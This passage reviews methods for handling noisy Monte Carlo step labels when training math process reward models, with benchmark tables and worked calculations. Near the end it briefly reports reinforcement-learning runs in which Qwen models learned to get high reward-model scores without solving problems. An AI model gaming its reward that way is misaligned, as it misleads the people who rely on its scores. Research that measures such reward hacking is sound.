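Ding and colleagues report that SCAN raised the ProcessBench F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 comes from prompting the model to judge steps, not from training it on raw Monte Carlo labels. A fairer comparison combines labels from QwQ-32B with either raw or SCAN-corrected Monte Carlo labels, using about 100,000 solutions in both cases. The average F1 was 52.5 with the raw labels and 60.8 with the corrected ones.

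SCAN-Base, the smaller dataset, has 101,000 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. SCAN-Pro adds about 96,000 from two other completers. The table compares classifiers trained on the two datasets with the one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Each pair gives the percentage of first errors found and the percentage of error-free solutions passed.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
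|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 | 56.5 |
| SCAN-Base | 67.1 / 81.9 | 55.6 / 69.5 | 44.9 / 45.4 | 41.6 / 52.7 | 56.8 |
| SCAN-Pro | 72.9 / 90.7 | 58.6 / 73.6 | 44.2 / 47.8 | 37.8 / 53.1 | 59.1 |

The SCAN classifiers find more errors than the one trained on human labels, but they reject about half of the error-free olympiad solutions. All three learned from MATH problems, so unfamiliar problems alone can't explain the difference. It may arise because success rates still affect the soft labels. A correct step just before an error might have a success rate of 0.4 and a self-confidence of 0.8, giving it a label of 0.5. A classifier trained on many such labels may learn to give low scores to any step that leaves a difficult problem unfinished.

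Ding and colleagues also report that the corrections reduce the noise ratio on ProcessBench from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama 3.1 8B as completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of this drop presumably comes from leaving out hard problems. In their ablations, the soft labels and the division by self-confidence each improved the classifier. A tolerance of two steps worked better than using only hard labels or only soft labels. Without the corrections, the classifier soon began to overfit the wrong labels. Ding and colleagues trained for a single pass because further passes led to rapid overfitting, more so on automatic labels than on human ones.

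Generating SCAN-Pro took 374.5 GPU hours, or about two days on a machine with eight GPUs. Ding and colleagues estimate that this is 6% of the computation ordinary Monte Carlo labelling needs. In a sample of 60 errors, their classifier handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

### Discarding continuations that repair the step

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* also addresses repaired errors. It uses a language model to check whether each successful continuation succeeded only by correcting the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. In Maya's solution, both successful continuations from step 3 redo the subtraction, so both count as failures. With no successes left, step 3 gets its correct label of 0.

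This language model acts as a judge, so the method still uses a second labeller. Its task is narrower than labelling whole solutions, because it is given only successful continuations. But it is prompted to judge directly whether the current step is correct, with the continuation as evidence.

Under the any-success rule, a flawed step loses its "correct" label only if the judge catches the repair in every successful continuation. If the judge misses each repair independently with probability 0.3, a flawed step with two successful continuations keeps its wrong label 51% of the time, and one with seven keeps it 92% of the time. A correct step with many successes is unlikely to lose its label, because the judge would have to reject them all. The filter should therefore wrongly reject correct steps mostly on hard problems, where a correct step may have only one success. In practice, the judge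 sees the same step each time, so its mistakes are probably correlated and these differences smaller.

The narrower task can also take more work. The training set has 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, so eight continuations per step could require up to eight million verdicts, whereas an ordinary judge would read each solution once.

The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is weak on its own. *FreePRM* lists the judge's average ProcessBench F1 as 32.6, while the classifier trained on the filtered labels reached 44.3. Reading a correct continuation probably makes errors easier to spot.

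### Letting the classifier change its own labels

The filter can't restore correct steps that the completer failed to finish. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses the classifier itself to correct those labels. It trains the classifier on the filtered labels, scores every training step, and replaces a label $y$ with the score $r$ whenever $|r - y|$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. It then retrains the classifier on the new labels. The paper runs three such rounds, with $\delta$ falling from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

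If a correct step is wrongly labelled 0 and the classifier scores it 0.9, replacing the label with the score changes it to 0.9. But if the step is flawed and the classifier has missed the error, the same replacement overwrites a correct label.

The average F1 rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 with filtered labels and 57.4 after relabelling. However, the F1 calculated from the published accuracies for filtered labels is about 47, so relabelling may have added closer to 11 points than 13. In best-of-8 selection with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the generator, average accuracy was 71.5% with raw labels, 74.7% with filtered labels and 75.9% after relabelling. Majority voting reached 75.8%.

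The experiment has no control in which the classifier trains for extra rounds on unchanged labels, so some of the last gain could come from the additional training. However, Ding and colleagues found that extra passes over automatic labels did harm.

### Can relabelling erase the flawed steps?

Class imbalance makes a classifier more likely to overwrite accurate "flawed" labels than accurate "correct" ones. The table uses the normally distributed evidence from earlier sections, with no wrong labels and a threshold of $\delta = 0.3$.

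| Flawed steps in the data | "Flawed" labels overwritten | "Correct" labels overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 28% |
| 10% | 70% | 5% |
| 3% | 88% | 1% |

All of these labels were right, so every change is a mistake. Surprisingly, the changes do no harm to an ideal classifier's decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Take a group of steps that the classifier can't tell apart, of which a share $p$ have the label "correct". After one round, their average label is

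$$\begin{cases} p^2 & \text{if } p < \delta, \\ p & \text{if } \delta \le p \le 1-\delta, \\ p(2-p) & \text{if } p > 1-\delta. \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 0.3$, relabelling changes a score of 0.9 to 0.99 and a score of 0.1 to 0.01, and leaves a score of 0.6 unchanged. It makes confident scores more extreme but moves none across 0.5, so it can improve or damage decisions only because real classifiers learn from limited data.

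With limited data, replacing labels with the classifier's own scores can remove isolated errors that it would otherwise memorise, but can also remove evidence it hasn't yet learned to use. Suppose an early version can't distinguish four steps that divide by zero from 96 sound ones, and scores all 100 at 0.96. The four "flawed" labels become 0.96, so nothing in the labels now marks these steps as errors, and later rounds can't recover the distinction.

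Overall label accuracy could rise despite this loss. In the earlier example with 30 flawed steps in 1,000, 94% of the labels were right. A classifier that scored every step at about 0.93 would overwrite all the "flawed" labels, including the 18 right ones. If any label above 0.5 counts as "correct", 97% of the labels would then be right, but no flawed step would still be labelled "flawed".

Subtracting the base-rate term from the classifier's log-odds before comparing its scores with the labels would treat the two classes more evenly. In the idealised example, the classifier would then overwrite 28% of the labels in each class, however imbalanced the classes are.

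### Accuracy by class before and after relabelling

If relabelling marked flawed steps as correct, the classifier should find fewer errors and pass more error-free solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports both accuracies for two classifier sizes, in the same order as before.

| Classifier and labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
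| 7B, raw | 33.2 / 92.7 | 21.5 / 77.8 | 12.6 / 60.1 | 12.9 / 54.6 |
| 7B, repairs removed | 55.6 / 94.5 | 41.9 / 78.5 | 22.5 / 61.2 | 20.8 / 55.7 |
| 7B, relabelled | 65.5 / 95.1 | 55.2 / 79.8 | 35.8 / 60.5 | 32.9 / 61.9 |
| 1.5B, raw | 29.7 / 89.3 | 17.2 / 76.9 | 11.4 / 65.9 | 8.1 / 49.3 |
| 1.5B, repairs removed | 39.5 / 76.2 | 31.7 / 70.4 | 17.1 / 57.6 | 16.9 / 47.6 |
| 1.5B, relabelled | 51.4 / 77.3 | 36.8 / 68.2 | 16.5 / 54.8 | 19.5 / 50.9 |

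Relabelling helped the 7B classifier find the first error in 10 to 13 percentage points more of the flawed solutions from every source, and it passed about as many error-free solutions as before, or more. The smaller classifier improved less, and on OlympiadBench it became slightly worse at both finding first errors and passing error-free solutions. Neither classifier became more likely to accept solutions in general.

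This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle the question for heavily imbalanced data. The paper doesn't report the share of flawed steps in its training set, and the repair filter had already added "flawed" labels before relabelling began. For individual rounds it gives only F1, which rose each time but could hide a shift between the two accuracies. It also doesn't report how many labels changed in each direction or compare the new labels with human ones. A set like VisualPRM400K-v1.1, with 3.57% of steps labelled flawed, would be a much harder test.

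### Copying labels from the final answer

*FreePRM* uses no continuations. It labels every step correct if the final answer is right and flawed if it is wrong. Maya's final answer is wrong, so all six of her steps are labelled flawed, including the first two, which are sound.

These labels are very noisy. If each step of a ten-step solution has a 10% chance of being the first error, and a solution with an error always reaches a wrong answer, about 41% of the correct steps before an error or in fully correct solutions get the label "flawed". The method tolerates such labels by letting the classifier express doubt. For each step it outputs three probabilities that sum to one: right ($p_t^r$), wrong ($p_t^w$) and a "buffer" ($p_t^b$), which counts towards whichever label the step has. The loss is

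$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \Big[\hat y_t \log\big(p_t^r + z_t p_t^b\big) + (1-\hat y_t)\log\big(p_t^w + z_t p_t^b\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the copied label, and $z_t$ is a random variable that equals 1 with probability $p_t^b$ and 0 otherwise. The last step has no buffer and a larger weight $w_t$, because the final answer is better evidence about that step than about any earlier one.

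Suppose the classifier assigns Maya's first step probabilities of 0.3 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.6 for the buffer, and the copied label is "flawed". With the switch on, the loss is −log(0.1 + 0.6), or 0.36. With it off, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The buffer reduces the penalty for an incorrect label on average, but not when the switch is off.

The random switch is meant to stop the classifier from putting all its probability in the buffer. *FreePRM* includes a proof that it does, but the proof seems to contain a sign error. As the buffer probability approaches 1, the expected loss approaches zero, so gradient descent would increase the buffer probability further. The classifier probably stays useful because the last step is supervised with no buffer available.

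The ablation fits this explanation. With a fifth of the data, the random switch raised the average F1 from 28.5 to 34.3, much less than the gain described earlier from weighting the last step more heavily.

Trained on all the data, the classifier scored 53.0, against 28.9 for one trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels for the same collection of solutions. On Omni-MATH it found 27.7% of first errors and passed 72.6% of error-free solutions, while the Math-Shepherd classifier found 4.0% and passed 95.0%. Some of this gap may come from a stricter decision rule, since copied labels make "flawed" far more common and *FreePRM* uses the threshold of 0.9 that worked best on ProcessBench itself. The results were also unstable. On OlympiadBench, the classifier passed 89.4% of error-free solutions when trained on 60% of the data, 40.4% with 80% and 67.8% with all of it.

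In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the buffer to a much smaller classifier, with 0.6 billion parameters, which reads the internal states of the model that wrote the solution. They balance the data by keeping equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Choosing among 32 solutions, their classifier got 137 of 260 competition problems right, while majority voting got 124. It also beat a version trained with plain cross-entropy. They tested only final answers, so the buffer's effect on false acceptance is unknown.

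### Spreading the blame for a wrong answer

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses final answers without copying them to every step. Its classifier estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a sound solution, $b_t$, and that it repairs a broken one, $c_t$. The probability that the solution is sound after step $t$ is

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,c_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

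Human labels from a fifth of PRM800K train the intermediate values, and outcome labels train only the final value. The gradient from a wrong outcome then passes back through all the steps.

Suppose the classifier gives Maya's solution a break probability of 0.02 for steps 1 and 2, 0.8 for step 3 and zero afterwards, with no chance of repair. The gradient that raises the break probability is about 40 times as strong for step 3 as for step 1, so training mostly affects the step already rated most likely to be the break. This penalises the sound steps much less than copying the label would, but if the classifier rates the wrong step highest, training on the outcome label reinforces the mistake.

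The paper reports that this classifier beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when guiding a beam search and 2.1% when supplying the reward for reinforcement learning. Part of the improvement may come from starting with the newer Qwen3-4B. A language-model judge also filtered the outcome labels, so they depend partly on a second labeller.

### Noise-robust losses and loss correction

The general literature on noisy labels offers two other approaches. Robust losses limit the influence of labels to which the classifier assigns a low probability. If $p$ is the probability assigned to the label, absolute error is $1-p$, and generalised cross-entropy is $(1-p^k)/k$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the log-odds.

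| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, k = 0.7 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

A robust loss gives wrong labels much less influence, but it does the same to right labels on rare errors that the classifier has missed. Absolute error is the extreme case. For any group of steps where more than half of the labels are "correct", the loss is smallest when the group's score is 1. The classifier accepts the same steps as it would under cross-entropy at a threshold of 0.5, but its scores no longer show how doubtful those steps are, so raising the threshold can't correct for imbalance.

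Loss correction keeps cross-entropy but accounts for the flips. With $a$ and $b$ again the flip rates for flawed and correct steps, training replaces the score $r$ inside the loss with

$$\tilde r = a + (1-a-b)\,r.$$

With unlimited data, $r$ then converges to the true probability that a step is correct. Suppose the classifier rightly scores Maya's step 3 at 0.1 but the label is 1. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.05$, $\tilde r$ is 0.455, and the correction reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the log-odds from 0.90 to 0.11.

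However, the correction needs both flip rates, and these aren't fixed for Monte Carlo labels. A developer could capture some of the variation by using a small set of human labels to estimate separate rates for different ranges of self-confidence. The correction also leaves the base rate unchanged, so the classifier would still need class weights or a higher threshold.

SCAN, the relabelling method and the buffer all use forms of cross-entropy. Their published comparisons don't include these general losses, so it is unclear whether a simple robust loss would match the three methods.

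### More precise success rates

Better sampling can reduce the random error in Monte Carlo labels. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with six continuations from each step and add more, up to 32, while the success rate remains uncertain. Steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 continuations on average, while those with rates below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

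This is a sensible way to allocate computation for soft labels. At a success rate of 0.5, using 20 continuations instead of the usual 16 reduces the standard error from 0.125 to 0.11. For hard labels, it puts the computation in the wrong place, because the important distinction is between a low success rate and zero. If the completer succeeds from a correct step 10% of the time, all seven continuations fail 48% of the time, compared with 19% for all 16.

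To reduce variance, the method also sorts continuations into three clusters by length and model confidence. But it weights each cluster's success rate by the number of continuations in that cluster, so the weighted average equals total successes divided by total continuations. The clusters can affect how many continuations the method runs, but not how it combines their results.

Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on about 200,000 solutions with these soft labels. With all four generators they tried, it beat a classifier trained on PRM800K in best-of-N selection, by 0.8 to 3.3 points on average. Some of their training problems come from MATH500, which is also one of the test sets. They don't compare their labels with human ones in the main experiments, and making the labels more precise wouldn't stop a completer from repairing a flawed step.

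### Training without labels or answers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* avoids Monte Carlo noise by using neither step labels nor known answers. It inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and reads the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives to each sign. It uses these probabilities to score how plausible each position of the first error is. The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a classifier built on the same model to choose the most plausible positions. This requires no second model, but the classifier in effect learns from Qwen acting as a judge.

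| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own signs, one solution at a time | 37 / 75 | 33 / 61 | 22 / 46 | 19 / 44 |
| Trained classifier | 44 / 89 | 41 / 72 | 35 / 55 | 34 / 48 |

Training improved both accuracies for every source, so the gain isn't just a shift in the threshold. The average F1 rose from about 37 to 48. *FreePRM* lists a slightly higher score, 52.2, for the same language model when it judges solutions in words and takes a majority vote. The classifier needs much less compute to run because it generates no text.

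The unsupervised classifier may also be harder to exploit in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned within 50 updates to get high scores without solving problems when its only reward came from a classifier trained on human labels for the same solutions. Training with the unsupervised classifier finished without this happening, though a general-purpose Qwen model eventually exploited both classifiers.

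Training on a model's own judgements can go wrong. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, scoring solutions together made some uniform answers look highly plausible, such as giving every solution "no errors" or "the first step is wrong". The method prevents this with a penalty that applies when these two answers make up more than about three quarters of a batch, and with a bonus for keeping several positions plausible.

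The penalty suits PRM800K, where most solutions contain an error. On a dataset like VisualPRM400K-v1.1, where roughly nine in ten solutions have no step labelled flawed, it would push the classifier to flag errors in correct solutions.
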